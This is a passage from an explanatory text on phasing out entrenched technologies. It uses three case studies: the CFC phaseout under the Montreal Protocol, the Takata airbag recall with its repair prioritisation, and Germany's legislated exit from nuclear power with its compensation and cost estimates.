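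Poorer countries objected that they had done little to cause the problem. Industrial countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs, but demand was growing quickly in China and India. The treaty gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years. Under the timetable they eventually followed, they froze consumption in 1999 at its 1995–1997 average, halved it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and ended it by 2010. The delay let them keep expanding their use for most of the 1990s, but a strict early deadline might have kept them out of the treaty.

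Industrial countries also agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Developing countries had also wanted the right to license the new technology, but DuPont and other producers blocked this. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country eventually ratified it.

From 1996, industrial countries could keep using small amounts of newly made CFCs if all the members agreed that the use was essential. An essential use had to be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, and have no feasible substitute. The main one was inhalers. These exemptions let governments set an early general deadline without endangering people with asthma. Members reviewed the exemptions regularly so that they would not become permanent.

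### Smuggling and hidden production

The bans stopped new production, but millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners still ran on CFCs. In the United States, taxes and shrinking supplies made it expensive to refill them legally. By the mid-1990s smugglers were bringing in thousands of tonnes a year, much of it from Russia, which had missed the deadline. Some labelled their cargo as recycled CFCs, which importers could still buy legally. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to require licences for all imports and exports.

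Licences cannot reveal a factory that nobody reports, but measurements of the air can. CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, shows how. In the early 2010s the atmosphere held roughly 5.6 million tonnes of it, and sunlight was destroying about 1/52 of this, or 108,000 tonnes, each year. The total was falling by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions had to be

108,000 − 50,000 = 58,000 tonnes a year

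Old foam and equipment could explain such leaks, but these should have declined slowly as the equipment disappeared. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, after 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The extra emissions came from the northern hemisphere, and other pollutants that reached Hawaii with them pointed to a source in eastern Asia.

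In 2019, Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down the source by using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with weather models, to trace where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

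China increased its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level. The monitoring worked, but the illegal production had continued for at least five years. Scientists could not locate the rest of it because there were too few stations nearby. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery is disappearing.

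Other emissions are legal because the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients, or feedstocks, for other chemicals. Governments assumed that only 0.5 percent of these feedstocks would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstocks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade.

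### Substitutes that warm the climate

HCFCs still destroyed some ozone, so the treaty's members later phased them out. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. A tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century.

UNEP listed the warming effects of the substitutes as early as 1989, and Maxwell and Briscoe noted in 1997 that some car executives already doubted the long-term future of HFC-134a. The switch was still worthwhile, since CFCs warm the climate even more and also destroy ozone. But HFC use grew with the demand for air conditioning, and HFCs became a second entrenched technology that users would have to give up.

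In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add HFCs to the treaty and cut their use by at least 80 percent over the following decades. WMO reports that 164 countries and other parties have ratified this Kigali Amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Governments could adapt the treaty's existing timetables, fund and technical panels to HFCs rather than create new ones.

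### Recovery of the ozone layer

WMO and UNEP assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022 they expected it to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These dates assume that countries keep their current policies. The next edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may revise them. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

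The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributed this to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which enclosed a larger area of very cold air. If chlorine had still been at its 2000 level, the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger. A steadier measure is the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals above Antarctica, which peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

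## Replacing what is already in use: the Takata airbag recall

Some airbags made by the Japanese company Takata became more likely to explode as they aged, so it was not safe to leave them in use until the cars wore out. Governments that banned CFCs could let most old refrigerators wear out, but carmakers had to find each affected car, persuade its owner to bring it in and fit a new part, which often had not been made yet.

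Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that about two dozen carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles worldwide. In the United States, the recalls cover about 67 million airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has confirmed 28 American deaths and counts at least 400 reported injuries. SlashGear's *One Of The Worst Automotive Recalls In History* puts the worldwide death toll at 36.

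### Why the inflators explode

An airbag's inflator is a metal canister of explosive propellant. In a crash, a spark lights the propellant, which produces gas that escapes through vents and fills the bag. Takata was the only major manufacturer whose propellant was ammonium nitrate, which is sensitive to moisture. According to an expert report for NHTSA, moist air slowly seeps into the canister, and repeated heating and cooling then damages the propellant. Damaged propellant burns so fast that pressure builds faster than the vents can release it, and the canister bursts, firing metal fragments through the airbag at the people in front of it.

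Orbital ATK's *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report*, an investigation for ten carmakers, found that inflators ruptured only under a combination of conditions, including propellant without a drying agent and long exposure to heat and moisture. A new inflator is therefore safe, but it becomes more dangerous each year, faster in Florida than in Minnesota.

One group of inflators was much more likely to rupture than the rest because Takata had let moisture into the propellant at the factory. Based on tests, half or more of these may rupture. Carmakers call the vehicles that contain them "Alpha" vehicles, which include certain Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003.

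Testing could also miss a dangerous type of airbag. Ford had not recalled the driver's airbag in its 2006 Ranger pickup because none of that type had ruptured during a programme of 1,900 tests on parts from hot, humid regions. In December 2015 one ruptured in South Carolina and killed the driver. Even if all 1,900 tests had been on that type, and 1 in 630 of those airbags ruptured when deployed, there would have been a 5 percent chance of seeing no ruptures.

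### From one faulty machine to every inflator

Honda began the first recall in November 2008, when Takata blamed a machine that pressed propellant at its factory in Washington state. Honda widened the recall several times up to 2011 as Takata's explanation changed. In April 2013 Takata and five carmakers recalled passenger airbags because of two other suspected factory faults. Some early ruptures involved manufacturing defects, which made it easier to believe that only certain batches were dangerous.

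Between August 2013 and May 2014, six inflators ruptured in cars these recalls did not cover, all in Florida or Puerto Rico. At NHTSA's urging, carmakers started replacing airbags in the most humid regions. After a driver's airbag failed outside those regions, NHTSA demanded national action in November 2014. Takata refused to declare a defect until May 2015. Twelve carmakers then had to replace about 23 million inflators in 19 million American vehicles.

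NHTSA still did not know the cause. Once researchers had established it, the agency and Takata agreed in May 2016 to recall every front inflator without a drying agent. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated that this would add 35 to 40 million inflators to the 28.8 million already under recall. This was the first recall whose scope matched the defect, and it came about seven and a half years after the initial one.

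### How long the queue was

Takata alone could not make enough replacements. NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order*, issued in November 2015, gives Takata's output as about 850,000 inflators a month. Three other suppliers, Autoliv, Daicel and ZF TRW, brought the total to about 2.8 million a month worldwide.

The length of the queue is the number of inflators outstanding divided by monthly output. According to Cars.com's *Takata Recall Update*, carmakers had fixed 22.5 percent of 23.4 million airbags by 9 October 2015, which left 18.1 million. Takata alone would have needed

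18.1 million / 850,000 ≈ 21 months

to supply them. NHTSA, which counted all 23 million, put it at 27 months.

A year later, the number recalled or scheduled for recall had reached 61 million. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics reports that carmakers had repaired 11.4 million by then, leaving 49.6 million unrepaired. Some of those repairs were temporary, because carmakers short of parts had fitted new copies of the same Takata inflator, which would also degrade in time. Good Morning America reported that 10 million of these replacements were eventually recalled.

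| Inflators still to fit | Takata alone | All four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 18.1 million (October 2015) | 21 months | 6 months |
| 49.6 million (October 2016) | 58 months | 18 months |
| 59.6 million (with second replacements) | 70 months | 21 months |

These figures assume that every replacement went to the United States, so the real queue was longer. They also treat inflators as interchangeable, but the recalls covered more than 200 vehicle models, and an inflator made for one generally did not fit another. Suppliers had to set up new production lines for old models, and testing a new part could take several months or more. An owner could wait a long time for one design while factories had spare capacity for others.

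Fitting the temporary copies still made sense. They added about 10 million repairs to the queue, but each replaced an old inflator with one that would be safe for years.

### Repairing the most dangerous cars first

There were too few parts for everyone, so NHTSA had to decide who should get them first. In 2015 it ordered carmakers to speed up the recall, which was the first time it had used that power, according to Carrier Management (2015). The carmakers ranked vehicles by the age of the inflator, exposure to humid heat, and whether the faulty airbag was on the driver's side, the passenger's side or both. The first group was generally cars from 2008 or earlier that had spent time in humid regions and had a recalled driver's airbag.

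The ranking mattered because the risks differed widely. When Takata tested 961 inflators of another type taken from cars, three ruptured, or about 0.3 percent. If Alpha inflators had a rupture rate of 50 percent and both kinds of car crashed equally often, replacing one Alpha inflator would prevent as many ruptures as replacing 160 of the other type.

Carmakers had to have enough parts for the first group by March 2016 and aim to finish the three main groups by the end of 2017. NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016) extended the scheme to 19 carmakers and 12 groups, the last two of which were for second replacements. It also set repair targets for each newly added group, rising from 15 percent of vehicles by the end of the first quarter after launch to 40 percent by the end of the second and 100 percent after ten quarters.

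NHTSA complained in the same document that some carmakers were slow to notify customers, or told them the recall was not serious. NHTSA also chose an independent monitor, the lawyer John Buretta, whom Takata had to pay. Buretta collected repair figures from each carmaker every two weeks, which let NHTSA see which ones were falling behind.

### What owners could do while they waited

An owner waiting for a part could keep driving, have the airbag disabled, borrow a car or stop driving. NHTSA advised most people to keep driving with the airbag working, because it was much more likely to protect them than to hurt them. It advised owners of the most dangerous cars to stop driving them.

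A rough calculation shows why. By October 2015, about one in ten drivers whose airbag was known to have ruptured had died. Suppose that a working airbag saves the driver's life in one deployment out of 500, or 0.2 percent. This figure is only an assumption, but it allows a comparison:

| Chance of rupture when the airbag deploys | Driver killed by a rupture | Driver saved by a working airbag |
|---|---|---|
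| 0.3 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent | 0.1 percent |

With a 0.3 percent chance of rupture, disabling the airbag would cause more deaths than it prevented. With a 50 percent chance, the airbag would kill 50 times as many drivers as it saved. The one-in-ten figure is probably too high, because ruptures that hurt nobody are less likely to be reported, but halving it would not change which choice saves more lives in either case.

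Disabling the airbag in an Alpha car would remove the larger danger but leave the driver without an airbag, so a quick repair was better. NHTSA told owners of the most dangerous Hondas and Acuras to drive only to the dealer. Ford and Mazda told some owners of 2006 pickups not to drive at all, and offered towing and loan cars. Other carmakers advised owners to keep the front passenger seat empty, a small inconvenience when only the passenger's airbag was faulty.

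Dealers did not have to lend cars to every affected owner, and could hardly have found 19 million to lend. Ordering all the affected vehicles off the road would have left many people without a way to get to work. Grounding the 737 MAX was simpler because a few dozen airlines operated the whole fleet.

European owners have faced broader orders. In June 2025, after an exploding airbag killed a woman driving a Citroën C3 in Reims, the French government pressed Citroën to tell owners of all affected C3 and DS3 cars to stop driving. Citroën gave the same instruction in Britain, for about 120,000 cars. Many owners then had no car while they waited for a repair. A stop-drive order removes the danger at once if owners obey it, which is much easier when a replacement part or a loan car is ready.

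### Why owners did not come in

*The State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2017) reports that the shortage of parts had largely ended by November 2017. Many cars remained unrepaired, including the most dangerous ones.

| Date | Inflators under US recall | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 23.4 million | 22.5 percent |
| October 2016 | 28.8 million | 40 percent |
| Autumn 2017 | 46 million | 43 percent |
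| December 2018 | 50 million | 67 percent |

The 2017 share comes from Krisher, an Associated Press reporter, and the 2018 figures come from Insurance Journal's *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018). The share rose slowly at first, partly because NHTSA kept adding vehicles to the recall. But Krisher notes that carmakers normally repair 75 percent of recalled vehicles within 18 months. They were only about halfway to their goal of replacing all the older, more dangerous inflators by the end of 2017.

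More than three-quarters of the vehicles under recall in 2017 were over ten years old. Many had changed hands, so carmakers often did not know who owned them. When Buretta's team checked the official addresses for one group of high-risk cars in Houston, it found reason to doubt 52 percent of the addresses.

Some owners who received a letter threw it away. In interviews and focus groups, people said they suspected a scam or a sales pitch, or did not know what an inflator was. One Spanish speaker had thrown away a notice written only in English. Others could not spare their only car and did not know they could borrow one for free. People the team followed through the repair found it easier than they had expected, unless the dealer did not have the replacement part.

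Dealers also had little reason to follow up with these customers, because recall work paid less than other repairs. Some dealers did not know that parts had arrived or that the carmaker would pay for a rental car.

### What raised the repair rate

Buretta sent pairs of canvassers, usually including a Spanish speaker, to the homes of Alpha owners in Houston and Dallas. At its peak, the canvassing was five times as effective as all the carmaker's other efforts in those areas combined, and it accounted for 85 percent of repairs to the targeted vehicles.

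Carmakers that contacted owners repeatedly by post, phone, email and text message also repaired more cars. After five months, their completion rates were nearly twice those of carmakers that sent occasional letters to owners of similar cars. This was not a controlled experiment, and Buretta was assessing his own team's advice. Carmakers that followed it may also have been trying harder in other ways. Completion varied widely even within one company, which had repaired 72 percent of one model and 24 percent of another.

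The 2006 Ford Ranger's repair rate improved the most. The Financial Express reports that it rose from 6 percent in January 2018 to 82 percent in October. Ford had warned some owners not to drive and offered to collect their trucks, which probably explains much of the increase. The repair rate for the high-risk Hondas reached 96 percent. These results suggest that carmakers can repair most of even an old fleet if they treat each car as urgent, though doing this for tens of millions of cars would be expensive.

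Repairs slowed once the owners who were easier to reach had brought their cars in. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020) counted 7.5 million repairs in 2019, or about 625,000 a month. Takata alone could have supplied more replacements a month than that in 2015, so repairs were now limited by how many owners brought their cars in.

In later completion figures, the number of airbags remaining can fall while dangerous ones are still on the road. Since 2022, carmakers with NHTSA's approval have been able to report separately the cars whose owners refused a repair or never answered. NHTSA subtracts the airbags in these cars from the number remaining, along with those in cars that owners have scrapped or exported.

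Scrapping a car does not always remove the danger. In March 2017 an exploding airbag badly injured an 18-year-old in Las Vegas. An insurer had written off her Honda after an earlier crash, and someone had then repaired it with a Takata inflator from a scrapped car. Her family had no reasonable way of knowing. New owners of buildings that contain asbestos can inherit a similar hidden danger.

### New recalls in 2026

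For years the recalls left out most Takata inflators that contained a drying agent. Carmakers hoped these inflators would last. A 2019 Northrop Grumman study found no sign of decay in the newer ones, but the company says its samples from cars were only about 6 to 10 years old.

In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled 1.6 million vehicles whose airbag inflators contain a drying agent, after monitoring found early signs of decay in some of the inflators. None had ruptured on the road. This went much better than in 2008, because researchers had kept testing ageing parts and the carmakers acted before anyone was hurt. But owners still have to wait. *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk* (Potter) reports that Honda will start sending interim letters on 18 December and that Toyota expects its replacement parts by early 2027.

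On 1 December Eric Green, who runs a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked officials in 56 American states and territories to make owners complete recall repairs. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) says that Green wants them to check for the repairs when a car is registered, inspected or sold. This would reach second-hand owners whom letters miss and let states stop individual cars without taking the whole fleet off the road. It could also take cars away from people who have no other transport, so states would need to exempt owners still waiting for a part and make sure other owners could get a loan car.

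## Legislating an exit and paying for it: nuclear power in Germany

Germany had no trouble finding what it wanted to withdraw, unlike the carmakers that fitted Takata's airbags. In 2010 it had 17 nuclear reactors, run by four large companies. But the reactors supplied over a fifth of the country's electricity, and the owners had property rights in them. Parliament voted to close the reactors, then to keep them running longer, and then again to close them.

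### From the 2000 agreement to the last shutdown

In June 2000 Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens reached an agreement with the utilities, and parliament made it law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. The law set no fixed end date, but a reactor had to close once it had used up its allowance. Owners could transfer unused allowances from older reactors to newer ones.

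In 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and pro-business Free Democrats raised the allowances enough to run each reactor for 12 more years on average. The coalition called nuclear power a "bridging technology" to use until renewables could take over. The extension was three months old when a tsunami hit Japan on 11 March 2011 and three reactors at Fukushima melted down.

Within days of the tsunami, Merkel's government ordered eight reactors, most of them among the country's oldest, to shut down for three months. According to *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016), an article in the industry outlet World Nuclear News, the German states carried out the order without independent advice on whether the plants were safe. German law let regulators stop a reactor that was breaking the rules or might be dangerous, and the tsunami had not revealed either problem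 in Germany. In 2013 a court ruled that the state of Hesse had unlawfully shut the two reactors at Biblis, partly because it had not given the operator a chance to comment first.

In June 2011 parliament voted by 513 to 79 to cancel the extension and give every reactor a fixed closing date. The eight reactors that were already shut never reopened, and the other nine were to close in steps by the end of 2022.

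Three reactors were still running when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Germany was then importing 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). The Free Democrats, by then in a coalition with the Social Democrats and Greens, wanted to keep the reactors running longer, but the Greens resisted. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the argument in October by letting all three run until 15 April 2023. The operators had planned for years to stop in December 2022 and had no fresh fuel, which would have taken more than a year to obtain. They ran the reactors on the fuel left in the cores, and in 2023 generated less than 2 percent of Germany's annual electricity.

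### Why a conservative government closed the reactors

Germany's anti-nuclear movement began in the 1970s, and the Green party was founded partly to oppose nuclear power. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread fallout over southern Germany and turned the Social Democrats against nuclear power too. By 2010 only Merkel's coalition still supported it, and the extension of reactor lifetimes drew large protests even before Fukushima.

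On 26 March 2011 more than 200,000 people marched against nuclear power. The next day, the Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, a state they had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. Keeping the reactors would have left Merkel defending an unpopular policy in every later election and made it harder to govern with the Greens in future.

Merkel, a trained physicist, said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risk because a country as technically advanced as Japan had not prevented the accident. The government's reactor safety experts reported in May 2011 that German plants were more robust than Fukushima's. But an ethics commission Merkel had appointed recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade.

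The exit was also less abrupt than it seemed. Utilities had been planning for the 2002 law until a few months earlier, and the new closing dates gave two of the four companies enough time to use up their original allowances. Renewables supplied about 17 percent of electricity in 2010. The government promised at least 35 percent by 2020, and they reached about 45 percent. In the meantime, Germany could trade electricity with its neighbours. *Green governments* (2020), a study of Baden-Württemberg, gives this trade as the reason Germany could close so much capacity at once.

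The policy stayed popular. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans supported the exit.

### What the owners were owed

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the 2011 law violated their property rights. The court upheld the exit but required the government to compensate for some of the losses, according to its summary of the ruling, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016).

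The court decided that the law was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything. Parliament could therefore limit the use of the reactors as long as it struck a fair balance between the owners and the public. The judges accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in Germany. But they said that for a high-risk technology that depends on public acceptance, parliament may also give weight to events that only change people's awareness of the risk.

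The court awarded nothing for the owners' biggest loss, the 2010 extension, because Parliament had granted the extra electricity as a matter of policy and the companies had neither earned it nor had time to adapt to it. The allowances from 2002 had stronger protection because they were compensation for the limits in the earlier law. RWE and Vattenfall could not use all of their 2002 allowances before their reactors had to close, while their competitors could.

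The government also had to compensate companies for investments they made in their reactors between 8 December 2010, when parliament passed the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry announced the temporary shutdown. The companies were entitled to believe that parliament would not reverse its policy so soon.

Agreement on the compensation sums took until 2021. Parliament had passed a compensation law in 2018 that would have paid the companies up to €1 billion, but they would not have learned the exact amount until 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The court ruled in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that this law had never taken effect and that parliament still had to fix the original fault.

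Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* lists the final payments:

| Company | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |
| Total | €2,427.5 million |

In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. These lawsuits included a case before an international tribunal in which Vattenfall had sought more than €4 billion.

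About €2.3 billion of the compensation, or about 95 percent, was for electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer generate. The court had pointed out that parliament could have avoided this problem by scheduling the closures differently, without changing the final closing date. Most of the compensation was therefore for a mistake in the timetable rather than for the decision to leave nuclear power.

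The government also lost money over a tax on nuclear fuel, which it introduced in 2011, soon after granting the extension, and collected until 2016. *Second Win For the Nuclear Industry in Germany Shatters Legal Design* (2017) describes how the Constitutional Court declared the tax void in 2017 because the state had no power to invent a tax of this kind. The government had to refund more than €6 billion plus interest to the same companies that received compensation for the exit. The refund was separate from that compensation and more than twice as large.

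### Who pays for dismantling and waste

The companies had always been responsible for dismantling their reactors and disposing of the waste, and had set aside money for it in their accounts. Much of that money was tied up in power stations and other assets that were losing value. If a company had failed, the public would have had to pay.

Auditors working for the government estimated in 2015 that dismantling the reactors and disposing of their waste would cost about €47.5 billion at 2014 prices. A law that took effect in 2017 divided the work between the operators and the state. The operators still have to dismantle the reactors and package the waste at their own expense, which accounts for roughly €30 billion of the estimate. The state took over storage and final disposal, and the operators paid €24.1 billion into a public fund to pay for both. That sum included a premium of about 35 percent,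 which freed the operators from liability if storage and disposal cost more than expected.

The premium could prove too small. Germany has no repository for its most radioactive waste. The law set a target of choosing a site by 2031, but in 2022 the federal company in charge of the search said it would take until at least 2046. If the fund runs short, taxpayers will have to make up the difference.

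Most of these costs do not belong in a calculation of whether the exit was worthwhile. Every reactor has to be dismantled eventually, and the existing waste needed a repository either way. The exit brought the dismantling forward and prevented some additional waste.

### What replaced the reactors

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of what the exit cost society. It uses hourly data on electricity production, prices and power plant emissions from 2010 to 2019. By 2019, Germany had lost about 12 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, more than half of what it had before Fukushima.

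To measure the effect of the exit, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning program to predict each power plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, wind and solar supply, and bottlenecks in the grid. They then ran it with the reactors closed and again with them open, and took the difference as the effect. The hourly detail matters because what replaces a reactor's output varies. On a windy night, losing a reactor might only mean that Germany exports less electricity, while on a still winter evening another coal plant has to start.

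Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and net imports had replaced most of the missing nuclear power. The change in net imports was mostly a reduction in exports, because Germany still exported more electricity than it imported in those years, but less than it would have with the reactors open. The researchers put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Burning coal releases fine particles that cause heart and lung disease, and gases that form more of these particles in the air. Wholesale electricity prices also rose.

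A draft of the study from 2019 gave a higher cost of $12 billion a year, or nearly €11 billion. It attributed about 1,100 deaths a year to the exit and more than 70 percent of the cost to deaths, which implies a value of roughly

0.7 × $12 billion / 1,100 ≈ $7.6 million

for each death. If the same share and the same value, about €6.8 million, applied to the published range, it would correspond to between 300 and 800 deaths a year.

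German reactors generated about 50 terawatt-hours a year less between 2011 and 2019 than in 2010. Dividing the published cost by this shortfall gives €60 to €160 per megawatt-hour of lost nuclear power, while wholesale electricity sold for about €30 to €50 per megawatt-hour. One year of these costs exceeds all the compensation the government paid the reactors' owners. The people who breathed the smoke received nothing, and few could have known they were affected.

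Other estimates of the harm are further apart. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* calculates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by keeping its reactors. WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, puts the figures at 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes up to March 2026 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). Both work out at about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so the gap comes from different estimates of how much extra fossil fuel Germany burned.

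WePlanet's figure of 950 million tonnes looks too high. If the reactors had kept generating as much as in 2010, they would have produced about 1,150 terawatt-hours more by March 2026 than they did. The figure therefore implies about 0.8 tonnes of added emissions for each missing megawatt-hour, which is close to what a hard-coal plant emits. That would be roughly right if coal had replaced all the lost nuclear power, but the hourly data show that lower exports also offset a large part of the loss.

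### Whether renewables would have grown anyway

Supporters of the exit point out that Germany burned less coal after it. Between 2010 and 2019, annual coal generation fell from about 260 to 170 terawatt-hours, and nuclear generation fell from about 140 to 75. Renewable generation rose from about 105 to 240, which was about twice the increase needed to replace the lost nuclear power.

Critics reply that the same wind and solar farms could have replaced coal instead. Whether they are right depends on how many of those farms would have been built if the reactors had stayed open. Renewables grew by 135 terawatt-hours and nuclear power shrank by 65, so if about half of the growth happened only because of the exit, the exit added as much clean electricity as it removed. If a quarter did, the added renewables made up for about half of the loss, and if none did, fossil fuels and trade had to cover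 all of it.

Nobody can directly measure how much of the growth in renewables the nuclear exit caused. The Social Democrats and Greens introduced generous payments for renewable power in 2000, the same year as the nuclear agreement, and the two policies had the same supporters. Closing reactors also left room on the grid and in the market for new suppliers. But the payments began 11 years before Fukushima, solar panels were getting cheaper worldwide, and Merkel's government had planned to expand renewables while extending the reactors' lives. Deschenes says that even after accounting for faster investment in renewables, coal and imports replaced most of the nuclear power. The exit probably sped up renewables somewhat, but it would have to explain a very large part of their growth to cancel the harm it caused.

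The study also compares the exit with letting the reactors keep running after 2011, which the 2002 law would not have allowed indefinitely. Several of the oldest reactors had nearly used up their allowances by then. Compared with the 2002 law, Merkel's decision after Fukushima cost much less than €3 billion to €8 billion a year. That range is better read as the cost of leaving nuclear power at all, a decision that goes back to Schröder.

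Another objection is that total carbon emissions may rise by less than Germany's. Power stations in the European Union need permits for their carbon emissions, and the number of permits is limited, so if German coal plants use more, factories and power stations elsewhere may have to use fewer. But this does little to reduce the overall cost estimate, because most of the cost comes from local air pollution.

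### How much accident risk the exit removed

The exit also prevented harm by removing the risk of a major accident. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years in total, with two major accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is about one for every 7,250 reactor-years. Germany had closed about ten reactors by 2018, and at that rate the chance of a major accident at one of them would have been

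10 / 7,250 ≈ 0.14 percent a year

The benefit of closing nuclear plants depends on how much damage an accident would do. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, or about €175 billion.

| Average damage per accident | Expected damage avoided each year |
|---|---|
| €175 billion (Fukushima) | €0.24 billion |
| €1 trillion | €1.4 billion |
| €6 trillion | €8.3 billion |

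Accident risk alone would justify a cost of €3 billion a year only if the average accident did more than €2 trillion of damage, most of what the German economy produced in 2011. A 2011 insurance study for Germany's renewable-energy association estimated the damage at around €6 trillion, but for an extreme case. Germany is densely populated, so an accident there could be worse than Fukushima, where the wind blew much of the radioactivity out to sea. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate, so the true risk could be several times higher. It could also be lower, because German reactors were better protected than Chernobyl's and did not face tsunamis.

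Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to find that the exit's benefits exceeded its costs. They suggest that psychology played a part, because a reactor accident is dramatic and memorable, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, also warns that alarm over Fukushima may have obscured the much larger number of deaths from air pollution each year.

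A supporter of the exit can accept all these figures and still disagree. Expected damage treats a small chance of losing a whole region the same as a steady number of deaths spread across the country, and many people would pay extra to avoid the first. Nuclear waste also leaves a burden for people who never used the electricity. A democracy is entitled to decide which risks it will live with, which was close to the court's reasoning in 2016. Critics can answer that the 81 percent who supported the exit in 2015 might have thought differently if they had known about the deaths from coal.

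Germany's decision to give up nuclear power was separate from its decision to do so before giving up coal. It closed its last reactor in 2023, but its coal law, passed in 2020, allows some coal plants to run until 2038. Evidence on air pollution suggests that closing coal plants first would have saved lives, so the order was probably wrong. But closing them first would also have meant closing mines in regions that depended on them, which neither Merkel's party nor the Social Democrats wanted to do in 2011. It is less certain whether giving up nuclear power was itself a mistake, because that depends on how much it sped up the growth of renewables and how much weight to give a possible nuclear disaster.

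The gas crisis gave critics another argument. Kaufman writes in Heatmap's *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) that Germany's plan to back up wind and solar power with Russian gas failed disastrously, with surging prices and factory closures. More reactors would have helped lower electricity prices in 2022. But Germany uses most of its gas for heating buildings and in industry, so reactors could have replaced only part of the Russian gas.

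### Dismantling and the debate in 2026

For a while after April 2023, the last three reactors could have been restarted fairly easily if parliament had changed the law. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026) reports that all three received their dismantling permits between April 2023 and September 2024 and that their operators are now taking them apart. Workers clean the radioactive pipework with chemicals, then cut up pumps, pipes and eventually the reactor vessel. Trained staff retire or find other work, and suppliers stop making parts. The cost of going back therefore rises over time, much as the cost of stopping a technology rises while it is spreading.

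People still disagree about how far the exit can be reversed. In June 2026 several former plant managers wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz, asking the government to stop dismantling the reactors. They relied on a report by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, described in World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The report concluded that up to 14 reactors could return to service and that investors would pay for the work without subsidies, if dismantling stopped and preparations began in January 2027.

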